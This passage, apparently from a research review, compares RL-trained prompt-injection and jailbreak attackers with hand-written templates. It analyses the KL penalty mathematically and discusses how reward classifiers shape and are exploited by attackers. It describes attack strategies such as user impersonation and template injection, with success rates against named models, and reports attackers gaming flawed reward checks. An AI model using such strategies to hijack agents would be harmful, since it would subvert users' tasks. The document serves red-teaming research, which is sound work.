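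The same combined template succeeded 85% of the time on average against Qwen3-4B, a small open model with no special defence, compared with 92% for PISmith. The template's failure against Meta-SecAlign therefore reflects the defence more than a general weakness of hand-written attacks. Yin, Geng and colleagues also tested three filters that screen the text before the model reads it. All three stopped the combined template more often than the bare instruction, probably because the template's well-known tricks make it easier to recognise. With the filter DataSentinel, for example, the template succeeded 12% of the time, the bare instruction 26%, and PISmith, whose attacks were not on any public list, 52%.

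### Newer targets

The most recent evidence comes from Yin, Jin and colleagues in September 2026. They took the attacker that had learned to beat GPT-5.6 Terra and ran it, without further training, against models it had never attacked. They compared it with AgentDyn's default template, a generic message marked as important instructions.

The template never succeeded against GPT-6 Luna, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, GLM-5.3 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash. The trained attacker succeeded in 21% of single attempts against GPT-6 Luna and in 47% of cases within ten attempts. Its single-attempt success rate on the other four ranged from 7% on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 71% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The same attacker model without reinforcement learning almost never succeeded against any of the five, so the instructions in its prompt don't explain the result.

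This comparison is fairer than the earlier ones because neither the template nor the attacker was adapted to the new targets. But it uses a single template to represent all hand-written attacks. That template is also public and appears in widely used benchmarks, so developers could easily have trained their models to resist it.

The attacker also beat the template on AgentDojo, which it had not trained on. The template never succeeded there against GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra, the two models on which direct training had failed. The attacker's single-attempt success rate was 10% against Terra, and an attacker whose training stopped at Luna reached 42% against Luna.

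### What templates might score with the same budget

A template in these studies usually gets one attempt per case, and nobody adjusts it to the target. By contrast, RL-Hammer makes almost 100,000 attacks on the target during training, and PISmith makes 15,000. AutoInject can make up to 260 queries per case, or almost 247,000 over the full benchmark, although it often stops early.

Extra attempts help even without learning, because an agent may respond differently to the same text. If a template had a 1% chance of working on each attempt in every case, 260 attempts would succeed at least once in 93% of cases. The real figure would be lower, since a given template probably never works in some cases. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the best template succeeds when given 260 attempts.

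Two models completed the user's task more often under attack than with no attack, probably in part because they had many attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed it in 75% of cases with no attack and in 98.5% under AutoInject. Chen and colleagues credit this to the part of the reward that favours completing the user's task. But a case counts as completed if any successful attack also leaves the user's task done, so the agent has many chances. GPT-5 nano's rate rose from 80% with no attack to 94% under random search. Random search used the same reward, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise comes from the reward and how much from repeated attempts.

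Random search is the best available control for the budget. It keeps the best suffix so far, replaces 30% of its tokens at random, and accepts the change if the score improves. On GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, it achieved more than 80% of AutoInject's gain over the best template. On the other three models it achieved about 30%. (The paper gives exactly 34.04% for random search on both Gemini models, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

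A second control supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues had the untrained attacker model generate suffixes and kept the best, again within the same budget. On the 144 banking cases, this scored 91% against GPT-4.1 nano, compared with 98% for the full method, and 17% against GPT-5 nano, compared with 37%. Most of the advantage over templates on easy targets comes from being allowed to search, while training adds more on robust targets.

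Neither control shows how well a template library would do if someone tuned it on the same target. With PISmith's 15,000 training queries, a tester could try 150 templates on all 100 training examples and keep the best. None of the three studies ran such a baseline. The closest is a search method in the PISmith comparison that rewrites the injection using a hand-written library of strategies, with an average of 114 queries per case. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, its success rate averaged 21%, three times the combined template's but far below PISmith's. Against the undefended Qwen3-4B, it reached 99%, slightly above PISmith's single-attempt rate.

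Tuned templates can score much higher than the ones in these comparisons. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) generated many variants of the formats that open models use to separate conversation turns, then searched them for templates that make planted text look like part of the conversation. The resulting attacks averaged 80% on AgentDojo across seven commercial agents, including ones based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), an automated search over complete templates reached between 86% and 98% on the DirectInject benchmark, against targets including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These scores can't be ranked against AutoInject's or PISmith's because the models and test cases differ, but they do show that the 20% scored by AgentDojo's best template is a poor guide to how well templates can do.

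Even untuned templates can be effective jailbreaks. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks on five models, including GPT-4o and two open models from OpenAI. The eight automated methods could query the target up to 100 times per request, while each set of templates got one query per template. A set of eight templates that disguise the request as a coding task succeeded on 91% of requests on average, and a set of five cipher templates on 89%. Only one automated method did better, at 99%. None of the attacks used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show how one would compare.

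The results depended heavily on the choice of templates. A third set in the same study, built on nested fictional scenes, averaged only 24%, and a researcher who had used it as the baseline would have concluded that templates fail. New templates also keep appearing. *The Trojan Example* (2025) describes a template-filling jailbreak that succeeded on the first attempt about 92% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper attributes this to the template's structure rather than to search.

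RL-Hammer's jailbreaks also succeeded 99% of the time against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They were compared only with the plain requests, which never worked, and another trained attacker, so the result can't show an advantage over hand-written templates.

### When the trained attacker writes a template

A trained attacker can beat every template on a list by writing one better template, and RL-Hammer often does this. Wen and colleagues found that it tends to end up using a single pattern for all goals. In one of their examples, it leaves the goal unchanged and adds a polite opening and closing. They note that in such cases a tester could discard the attacker model and use the learned prefix and suffix directly. The gap between RL-Hammer and the enhanced prompt would then be a gap between two templates, and RL-Hammer's took almost 100,000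 attempts to write.

Some of its attacks are more complex. The published example against GPT-5 breaks the goal into a long list of asserted facts, assumptions and expected outputs. A template would need several slots to reproduce it. Wen and colleagues don't report how well any of the learned texts work without the attacker model.

These learned patterns are also specific to their targets. An attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-70B and 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1% on GPT-5 and 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it did no better than the bare request. One would expect this from a template tuned to a particular model. This specificity makes training useful even if the attacks contain nothing new, because a developer can produce a suitable template for each model without waiting for a person to write one.

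AutoInject's attacks are templates by design, with fixed text and a 30-token slot for a learned suffix. In the paper's description of the experiments, the fixed text is the bare-instruction template, but in the appendix it is the template that impersonates the user. Both are also among the six baselines, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the bare instruction alone scores 0.5% while the impersonation template alone scores 23.6%. How much of the 58% comes from the learned suffixes therefore depends on which template the experiments used.

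Unlike RL-Hammer's prefix and suffix, AutoInject's suffixes don't reliably work as fixed text. The most successful recurring suffix worked on 70 of the 949 cases (7%) on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a transfer test, suffixes learned against GPT-5 nano averaged 56% success on Gemini 2.5 Flash over eight cases from different domains, but less than 2% over 16 banking cases. Much of AutoInject's advantage therefore seems to come from fitting a suffix to each case, which a grammar with enough blocks might also do but a list of finished templates can't.

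People also supply part of the attack in the other systems. PISmith's prompt includes an attack strategy, and the study doesn't compare the trained attacker with a fixed template based on that strategy, which would be an informative baseline. An AutoInject-style attacker in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) is given four examples at a time from a pool of 16 hand-written suffixes. When such an attacker beats templates, we can't tell from the score alone how much of its success comes from training rather than from the material people gave it.

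The cases that AutoInject solved and all six templates missed are the clearest evidence that training can find attacks beyond a particular list of templates. But six fixed templates cover far less than a grammar that recombines their parts. A combination of two templates, or one of the many other framings that testers already know, might solve the same cases. To rule that out, researchers would need to run the grammar on those cases with a comparable budget, then examine how AutoInject's attacks work in the cases the grammar still misses.

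## How does the KL penalty change what is found?

The KL penalty limits how far an attacker can move from the language model it started as. RL-Hammer and PISmith dropped the penalty, while AutoInject kept it. Their developers disagree partly because they want different things from an attacker. Mathematically, though, if the penalty's weight β is above zero, a fully trained attacker keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for attacks that work equally well.

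### What the penalty does at the optimum

Let π(*a*) be the probability that the attacker writes attack *a*, π₀(*a*) the probability that the reference model writes it, and *R*(*a*) its average reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ π(*a*) *R*(*a*) − β Σ π(*a*) log[π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)].

The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the attacker is identical to the reference model and large when the attacker often writes attacks that the reference model rarely writes.

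*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible attacker. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(*a*) to zero:

*R*(*a*) − β(log[π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for log π(*a*) gives log π₀(*a*) + *R*(*a*)/β plus a constant that is the same for every attack. The optimum is therefore

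π*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) exp(*R*(*a*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the reference probability of each attack by a factor that depends only on the attack's reward. If all the attacks in a strategy earn the same reward, the formula also holds for the strategy as a whole.

Suppose that two strategies always succeed and earn a reward of 1, and that everything else fails and earns 0. The reference model uses the common strategy in 1 of every 100 attacks and the rare one in 1 of every million. The optimum for several values of β is:

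| β | Common strategy | Rare strategy | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% | 97.3% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 0.006% | 40.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 0.01% | less than 0.001% |

At β = 0.1, for example, each successful attack's reference probability is multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000, and then divided by *Z*. At every positive β, both strategies get the same factor, so the common one remains 10,000 times as frequent as the rare one.

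As β approaches zero, the failures disappear and the successes keep their relative frequencies, so a tester would get the same mix of attacks by sampling from the reference model and discarding the failures. In the example, training makes the rare strategy 100 times as frequent, so the tester would need 100 times as many samples from the reference model to see it equally often. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share *p* of the reference model's attacks succeed, training can make a successful attack at most 1/*p* times as frequent. Training can save many queries if *p* is small, but at the optimum it doesn't favour unusual attacks over ordinary ones.

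The rare strategy can overtake the common one if it works sufficiently better. The ratio between their frequencies changes by a factor of exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in average reward. To overcome odds of 10,000 to 1, the rare strategy needs an advantage of β × log(10,000), or 9.2β. At β = 0.1 that is 0.92, so a rare strategy that always works would become the more frequent one only if the common strategy worked less than 8% of the time. At β = 0.01 an advantage of 0.092 is enough. A low β therefore matters most when the unusual attack is only slightly better than the usual one.

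The penalty keeps the attacker close to a reference language model and has no direct connection to any list of templates. If the reference model often uses a strategy that a tester's grammar lacks, the penalty does little to suppress it. The reference probabilities also depend on the attacker's prompt. If a developer describes a strategy in the prompt, its probability might rise from one in a million to one in a hundred. This would change its odds relative to equally successful strategies, which adjusting β cannot do as long as β stays positive.

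### What decides the winner when β is zero

The optimum is unique for every positive β, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes, because the penalty makes the objective strictly concave. At β = 0 this no longer holds. In the example, an attacker earns an average reward of 1 whether it always uses the common strategy, always uses the rare one, or mixes the two. Because all of these score the same, the result depends on which strategy the attacker happens to try first and how quickly training reinforces it.

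With odds of 10,000 to 1, the common strategy will nearly always win. At RL-Hammer's 64 attacks per step, it should appear within the first few steps, while the rare strategy would take about 15,600 steps on average. By then nearly every attack would succeed with the common strategy, so a success with the rare one would have no advantage over the others. The common strategy's growth would probably also have pushed the rare one's probability below its original one in a million. Removing the penalty allows a rare strategy to win but doesn't make the attacker search for it.

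Chance has more influence on which strategy an attacker learns when several are about equally common at the start. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer, which has no penalty, settled on different strategies when trained with different random seeds. One run produced polite, deferential injections, and another produced commanding ones that told the agent to drop its original task. A developer who trains without a penalty can therefore collect several strategies by training several attackers. If each run were equally likely to settle on either of two strategies, five runs would have a 94% chance of finding both. Repeated runs would help much less in the 10,000-to-1 case.

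*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the objective of maximising average reward. On this account, the KL penalty counteracts the collapse without removing its cause, and it works only if developers tune its weight carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that rare successes earn more and the penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

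Some theoretical guarantees about the KL penalty are too weak to ensure that testers will see rare attacks. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every action some probability, the penalised optimum does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The rare strategy in the example satisfies this guarantee with a probability of 0.01%, but a tester who reads 1,000 of the attacker's outputs will probably not see it.

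Reversing the direction of the penalty doesn't remove the problem either. The usual KL divergence averages over the attacks that the trained model writes, while the "forward" version averages over those that the reference model writes, so it should penalise the attacker for abandoning any of them. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies strategy collapse in training with automatically checked rewards, proves a limit on what the forward penalty preserves. If the best strategy's reward is at least Δ higher than every other's, the others together keep at most β/Δ of the probability. With a gap of 0.5 and a penalty weight β of 0.01, that is at most 2%.

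### The first sweep

Perez and colleagues introduced this penalty to automated red-teaming in 2022 to keep the attacker from repeating a single question that earned a high reward. Both the attacker and the target were versions of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. A hand-written prompt made the target act as a chatbot, and the attacker's prompt was the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone.

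Perez and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked, and its success rate rose from 3.7% to 8.7%. They made only one pass through this data to keep the questions varied. This fine-tuned model was both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference model for the KL penalty. The reward was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* was the probability that a classifier assigned to the reply being offensive. The attacker received 4.6 for a reply rated 99% likely to be offensive, twice as much as for one rated 90%. It received −3 if its own output had no question mark.

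The training loss was α times the KL penalty plus (1 − α) times the reinforcement-learning loss. Perez and colleagues tried α values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. They compared 2,598 questions from each method with the same number written by paid human adversaries, who had been talking to other chatbots.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Word overlap between questions | Unique three-word sequences |
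|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no training | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned on successes | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The overlap score is Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a question shares with other questions from the same source. A higher score means less variety.

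At α = 0.4, the attacker did slightly better than the human adversaries and its questions were only a little less varied. Lowering α to 0.35 doubled the success rate but nearly halved the share of unique three-word sequences. At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what someone would do if they were invisible. Three settings are too few to show whether there is a sharp threshold between 0.4 and 0.35, but the penalty clearly has a narrow useful range in this experiment.

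The human questions are a somewhat unfair comparison because the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt to Gopher. The questions also seem to have worked differently, since about 36% of them were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19.5% of those from the trained attackers. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other by finding different failures.

The "invisible" questions are a useful test of the theory. Nobody told the attacker to ask about invisibility, and a tester looking for offensive replies might not have thought of such an innocent question. But questions about hypothetical powers are common icebreakers, so Gopher probably wrote them fairly often before reinforcement learning. If so, training found a weakness that people had not listed, using questions the reference model was already likely to write.

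### Later sweeps

Hong and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with much smaller models. Their attacker was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. It received the first four words of a film review and added a few more, then another GPT-2, the target, continued the text. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the continuation was toxic. The main experiments set the KL penalty weight β to 0.001, and the sweep also tested higher and lower values.

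Hong and colleagues found that increasing β, the weight on the KL penalty, made the attacks more varied but much less successful. They measured variety by shared word sequences and by the similarity of sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. Changing β alone never matched both the success and the variety they achieved by keeping β at 0.001 and adding an entropy bonus and novelty rewards.

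They give two reasons why tuning the penalty weight β isn't enough. First, a strong penalty makes the attacker imitate a reference model that may be poor at red-teaming. Second, neither the reward nor the penalty encourages new attacks, since the penalty compares an attack with the reference model's output and not with the attacker's earlier attacks. An attacker can therefore stay close to the reference model and remain fairly random while still repeating the same few successful attacks.

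Wen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer with the KL penalty's weight, β, set to 0, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. The attacker reached nearly perfect training reward at 0, settled at a noticeably lower level at 0.01, and did worse still at the larger values. One reason to use the penalty when training an assistant is to preserve the original model's general abilities, which they argue an attacker doesn't need. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and time because the reference model doesn't have to process every attack. They note that Mistral's developers also dropped it when training Magistral, a reasoning model.

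In all three sweeps, a weaker KL penalty produced more successful attacks. Perez et al. and Hong et al. also found that it reduced the variety of attacks. Wen et al. plotted only training reward, so their sweep can't show whether variety fell. It also can't support their explanation that the penalty limits exploration of effective strategies, because reward may have risen when the model used one strategy more reliably.

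At β = 0.01, the KL penalty should barely lower the reward of an attacker at the optimum. With a maximum reward of 1, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of a successful attack by exp(100), a number with 44 digits. Even if the reference model wrote a successful attack only once in a trillion attempts, an attacker at the optimum would succeed almost every time. So if the software's β means the same as the β in the formula, the loss of reward must have come from the penalty slowing or stalling training before the attacker got near the optimum.

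One plausible cause is that early successes are rare. A few lucky ones could move the attacker in a useful direction. But when a group has no successes, only the penalty changes the weights, so a long run of such groups could undo some of that progress. Wen and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a developer could add a small penalty once successes are common without losing much reward.

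### Two parts with opposite effects

Yin, Geng and colleagues made a more specific argument against the penalty when they designed PISmith. The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

*D*(π ‖ π₀) = *H*(π, π₀) − *H*(π).

Here *H*(π) = −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*) is the entropy of the attacker, which is high when its attacks are varied. *H*(π, π₀) = −Σ π(*a*) log π₀(*a*) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the attacker writes attacks that the reference model is unlikely to write. The KL penalty therefore rewards varied attacks and penalises those that are improbable under the reference model.

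For a red-teamer these two effects conflict. Yin, Geng and colleagues argue that entropy helps the attacker discover rare weaknesses, while the cross-entropy ties it to a general-purpose model that knows nothing about effective attacks. The earlier example shows how large the second effect can be. If we treat each strategy as a single choice and set β to 0.1, four possible attackers score as follows:

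| Attacker | Reward | Entropy part | Cross-entropy part | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always the common strategy | 1 | 0 | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Always the rare strategy | 1 | 0 | −1.38 | −0.38 |
| Half of each | 1 | +0.07 | −0.92 | 0.15 |

An attacker that always succeeds with the rare strategy scores worse than the untrained model, which fails 99% of the time. The attacker that uses both strategies equally earns a small bonus for variety but loses far more because half its attacks are improbable under the reference model. Without the cross-entropy part, this mixed attacker would score highest of the four, at 1.07.

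This is why PISmith has an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The evidence for the argument is suggestive but indirect. Plain GRPO with the penalty lost its entropy early in training against Meta-SecAlign-8B, so the entropy part of the penalty, at the weight used, was too weak to keep the attacker exploring. But the ablations compare whole components and don't vary the weight of the penalty. PISmith's objective as written has no KL penalty, yet without the entropy bonus it did little better than plain GRPO. Removing the penalty was therefore not enough in this setting, although RL-Hammer had done best without it (β = 0).

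### The case for keeping it

Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed questions because these can expose failures that ordinary users might encounter. Hong and colleagues also describe the penalty as a way to keep attacks close to natural language. A model that responds badly to a meaningless string may have a real weakness, but developers learn less from it about how people will misuse the system.

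The penalty can also limit exploitation of the reward model, which *Advantage Matching* gives as a standard reason for using it. A learned classifier makes mistakes, and an attacker trained hard enough may find text that scores well without causing a real failure. Such text is often improbable under the reference model, so the cross-entropy part of the penalty penalizes it heavily. This protection is weaker when the misleading text is ordinary, because a common question that causes a real failure and an equally common one that the classifier misjudges are penalized alike.

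Chen and colleagues kept the penalty in AutoInject because it "stabilizes training". They used β = 1 for all the GPT, Claude and Gemini models and 0.1 for two small open models, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B, where they wanted more exploration. They also changed the number of training iterations, the warm-up period and other settings for those two models, so comparing the two values wouldn't isolate the effect of β.

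Wen and colleagues reply that RL-Hammer's attacks remained readable without a penalty. Their attacker started as a fluent language model, and the reward did not favour gibberish. In one check, a filter for improbable text flagged none of its attacks, compared with 85% of those from GCG, an older method that uses an open model's gradients to search for effective strings.

RL-Hammer's format rule helped keep outputs readable, as a KL penalty might, since without the rule some outputs turned into random tokens. Its success check is also unusually hard to fool because it looks for one exact action. The fluency result is therefore weak evidence that attackers trained against a classifier's score without a KL penalty would stay fluent.

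In PISmith, Yin, Geng and colleagues discard the cross-entropy part of the KL penalty because it discourages unfamiliar attacks, but it also discourages incoherent ones. They explain that a plain entropy bonus would dominate training while successes are rare and make the attacks incoherent, so they switch the bonus off whenever entropy is above a fixed level. A developer who removes the cross-entropy part may need another safeguard against incoherence, such as a format rule or a limit on entropy.

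Keeping the penalty doesn't guarantee readable text either. Hong and colleagues added a separate penalty for gibberish when their attacker wrote instructions for chatbots. With β = 1, AutoInject repeatedly produced suffixes made of disconnected words, including several variations on one liturgical term. Chen and colleagues suspect that these came from examples in the attacker's prompt. If so, the prompt had made such strings likely under the reference model, and the penalty would have done little to discourage them.

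### Why the values can't be compared

AutoInject's β is 1,000 times Hong and colleagues' and 100 times the value that noticeably reduced RL-Hammer's reward, but its penalty was not necessarily stronger by the same factors.

| Study | Weight of the penalty | Reward | Reference model | What was measured as the weight varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | α of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 | Classifier score with no upper limit | Fine-tuned Gopher, 280 billion parameters | Success and variety of wording |
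| Hong and colleagues | β of 0.001, with higher and lower values | Classifier probability, 0 to 1 | GPT-2, 137 million parameters | Success, variety of wording and of meaning |
| Wen and colleagues | β of 0, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05 | Attack success, 0 to 1 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Training reward |
| Chen and colleagues | β of 1, or 0.1 for two targets | Weighted sum, at most 1.8 | Qwen model, 1.5 billion parameters | No separate sweep |

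The optimum depends on the ratio *R*/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Dividing Perez and colleagues' loss by 1 − α converts their α to a β of about 0.43 for α = 0.3 and 0.67 for α = 0.4. Both values are much higher than RL-Hammer's, but a confidently offensive reply could earn a reward of 4.6 or more in Perez and colleagues' experiment, while RL-Hammer's reward never exceeds 1.

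GRPO complicates the comparison further because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If one attack in eight succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the differences in reward and makes the penalty a third as strong relative to them. If every attack in a group fails, the rewards don't differ and only the penalty affects the update. The effect of the same β therefore changes during a training run.

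The penalty also depends on an attack's length, because the KL divergence of a whole attack is the sum of the divergences at each token. A long attack can therefore build up a larger penalty than a 30-token suffix. Some implementations average the divergences and others add them up, which can change the penalty's effective weight by a factor of 100 for a 100-token attack. This could also explain part of the unexpectedly large loss in RL-Hammer's sweep.

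A short run, such as AutoInject's 260 queries per case, may end before the penalty has much effect, because the penalty starts at zero and grows only as the attacker moves away from the reference model. According to the formula, with β = 1 and a maximum reward of 1.8, the ratio of the best suffix's probability to a worthless one's would be only six times what it was under the reference model. We can't judge AutoInject's success from that figure, because GRPO rescales its rewards and the search keeps the best suffix it has seen, even if the final attacker is unlikely to write it again.

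A more comparable measure would be the KL divergence the attacker reached, reported for the whole attack alongside its success rate. Two attackers with the same divergence have moved equally far from their reference models, whatever their β. Even then, the same divergence means something different for a small GPT-2 and an instruction-tuned Llama, because the two models are likely to produce different attacks before training.

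### What the sweeps leave unmeasured

None of the five studies measured how the number of strategies found outside a fixed set changes with β. Perez and colleagues measured variety in the text of the attacks, as did Hong and colleagues, but an attacker can change its wording or topic while using the same strategy. Wen and colleagues compared strategies across random seeds, but only at β = 0. Neither Yin, Geng and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues swept β.

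Researchers could fill this gap by fixing an attack grammar in advance and training several attackers at each of several values of β, including zero. They would then sort the successful attacks by strategy and count those the grammar cannot generate. Each value needs several runs because a single run at β = 0 may reveal only the strategy that the attacker happened to converge on.

The researchers should also record the probability of each successful attack under the reference model, which training with a KL penalty already computes. Suppose attackers trained at β = 0 find strategies that penalised attackers miss. If the reference model produced those strategies very rarely, the penalty was probably suppressing unfamiliar attacks. If it produced them often, the penalised attackers should have found them too, so the penalty more likely slowed their training.

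## How do the reward model and its training data shape what is found?

Training makes an attack more common if the reward model scores it highly, whether or not the score is correct. The attacker learns nothing from a real failure that the reward model misses, and it learns from a harmless reply wrongly flagged as a failure exactly as it would from a success.

Suppose that 1% of the reference model's attacks cause a failure that the reward model always misses, and 0.1% cause one that it always recognises. Another 0.5% get a harmless reply that it always mistakes for a failure. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, the mix of attacks at the optimum is:

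| Result of the attack | Reference model | Optimal attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure, recognised | 0.1% | 16.5% |
| Real failure, missed | 1% | 0.008% |
| Harmless reply, false alarm | 0.5% | 82.7% |
| Harmless reply, no reward | 98.4% | 0.7% |

The measured success rate rises to 99%, but the true rate rises only to about 17%. The missed failures were the most common kind at the start, and training makes them about 130 times rarer. A reader would be far more likely to notice one in the untrained model's attacks than in the trained model's.

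A reward model's errors do less harm when they are spread evenly across strategies than when they cluster around one kind of attack or reply. If the model misses one in five real failures whatever the strategy, every successful strategy receives an average reward of 0.8, and their relative frequencies stay the same. Where errors cluster depends partly on the examples the reward model was trained on.

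### A classifier trained on earlier conversations

Perez and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise offensive replies by fine-tuning a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a public dataset of conversations. They also took the human adversaries' questions from this dataset. The classifier agreed with 84.5% of the dataset's labels. They found that existing tools such as Perspective API, which ignored earlier turns of a conversation, were less accurate.

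The classifier also learned to use a turn's position in the conversation as a cue for offensiveness. People opened every conversation in the dataset, so they wrote all the odd-numbered turns, and those turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the chatbot's. When Perez and colleagues ran the classifier on their attacker's opening questions and the chatbot's replies, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. Adding a "Hello" turn before each question, which made the question the second turn, cut the number of flagged questions by the same factor. The error didn't affect the reward, which depended on the replies. But testing the classifier on its own dataset could not have revealed the error, because position does predict offensiveness there.

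Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. If a classifier raises many false alarms, they recommend using it only to propose candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They consider missed failures worse, and suggest lowering the threshold for calling a reply offensive to catch more of them. A lower threshold helps when sorting finished attacks, but it wouldn't have changed their attacker's training, because the reward rose smoothly with the classifier's probability instead of depending on a threshold. They also used the same classifier to measure the final success rates, so those rates include any classifier mistakes that the attacker had learned to exploit.

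### Labels from the target's own outputs

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, objected to starting with a ready-made classifier at all. If developers can already recognise a failure automatically, they can filter it out of the model's training data or its outputs, and finding more examples adds little. They proposed building the classifier from the target's own behaviour, in three steps:

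1. Explore: sample many outputs from the target, group them by similarity, and draw equally from each group so that unusual outputs are represented.
2. Establish: have people label this sample, then train five classifiers on the labels.
3. Exploit: use reinforcement learning to train an attacker, here GPT-2-large, to write prompts whose completions the classifiers score as harmful. A further reward encourages varied prompts.

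They first tried this on toxic text from GPT-2-xl, with an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. This classifier marked fewer than 1% of GPT-2-xl's ordinary sentences as toxic. The five new classifiers correctly identified 76% of the toxic sentences and over 99% of the non-toxic ones. After the attacker was trained, the original classifier marked 31% of the completions to its prompts as toxic. Since the reward came from the five new classifiers, the attacker had not merely exploited mistakes specific to them.

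In the main experiment, the team tried to get a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to make false statements. Contractors labelled 20,000 of the model's statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The team added the third label after reading the samples, because many were opinions or were too vague or obscure to call true or false. The task was hard even for people, and the two labellers for each statement agreed 60.5% of the time.

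Casper and colleagues named this dataset CommonClaim and compared it with CREAK, an existing set of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. They also tested CommonClaim's 20,000 statements with ChatGPT's labels, which matched the human labels only 54% of the time. They trained new classifiers and attackers in each case.

| Training data for the classifiers | Ordinary outputs classed as false | Attacked outputs classed as false | What the attacker elicited |
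|---|---|---|---|
| CommonClaim, human labels | 30% | 74% | Text about US politics |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text |
| CommonClaim, ChatGPT labels | 17% | 76% | Toxic text and code-like nonsense |

All these percentages are based on the classifiers' own labels. By that measure the attacker trained with CREAK did best, but most of the text it elicited made no claim that could be true or false. A classifier with only two labels must assign one of them to such text, and the attacker found text that the classifier labeled "false".

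Casper and colleagues credit the "neither" label with making the reward harder to exploit, but their test with ChatGPT's labels suggests that the label isn't enough. ChatGPT labeled 38% of the statements "neither", about twice as often as people did, and the attacker still produced text that showed no tendency to be false.

Accuracy on held-out examples also didn't predict which classifiers would give a useful reward. Only those trained on human labels did, yet they recognised just 44% of the common-knowledge falsehoods, compared with 63% for those trained on ChatGPT's labels and 75% for those trained on CREAK. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each uses a different set of labels.

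It's also unclear how well the human-labelled version worked. Both of its attackers wrote about American politics, although the labelled data contained very little on the subject. None of the statements labelled false mentioned Republicans, and only one mentioned Democrats. Casper and colleagues infer that the classifiers had generalised and learned that the model's political statements were often false. The classifiers may instead have seen too little political text to judge it, and the attackers may have exploited their mistakes. Some of the published completions are garbled fragments, and the paper reports no human check of how many were false.

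None of the studies discussed here changed only the reward model's training data and then counted the strategies the attacker found. The ChatGPT test comes closest, because it changed the labels but kept the statements, the target and the training method. The new labels moved the attacker from politics to toxic text and nonsense. But this result describes topics rather than counting strategies, and it comes from two runs for each set of labels. The two runs with ChatGPT's labels also differed, with published examples about sexual violence from one and examples resembling computer code from the other.

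### Checking for an exact action

Prompt injection often allows a simpler reward, because the attacker wants the target to do something specific. The exact check that Wen and colleagues used for RL-Hammer should rarely count a failed attack as a success. But it gives no reward for harm that isn't on the list of goals, or for an attack that nearly succeeds, such as one that makes an agent send the right password to a slightly wrong address.

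An exact check can still be wrong if the code doesn't match the rule it is meant to enforce. In one of OpenAI's training tasks for GPT-Red, the target had to avoid emojis, symbols and pictograms. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the code would count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this, and one training run came to specialise in them. OpenAI uses attacks from that run as one of its robustness tests for GPT-5.6, so a good score on that test partly reflects how well a model avoids replies that a flawed check would wrongly count as violations.

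### Scoring jailbreaks with a rubric

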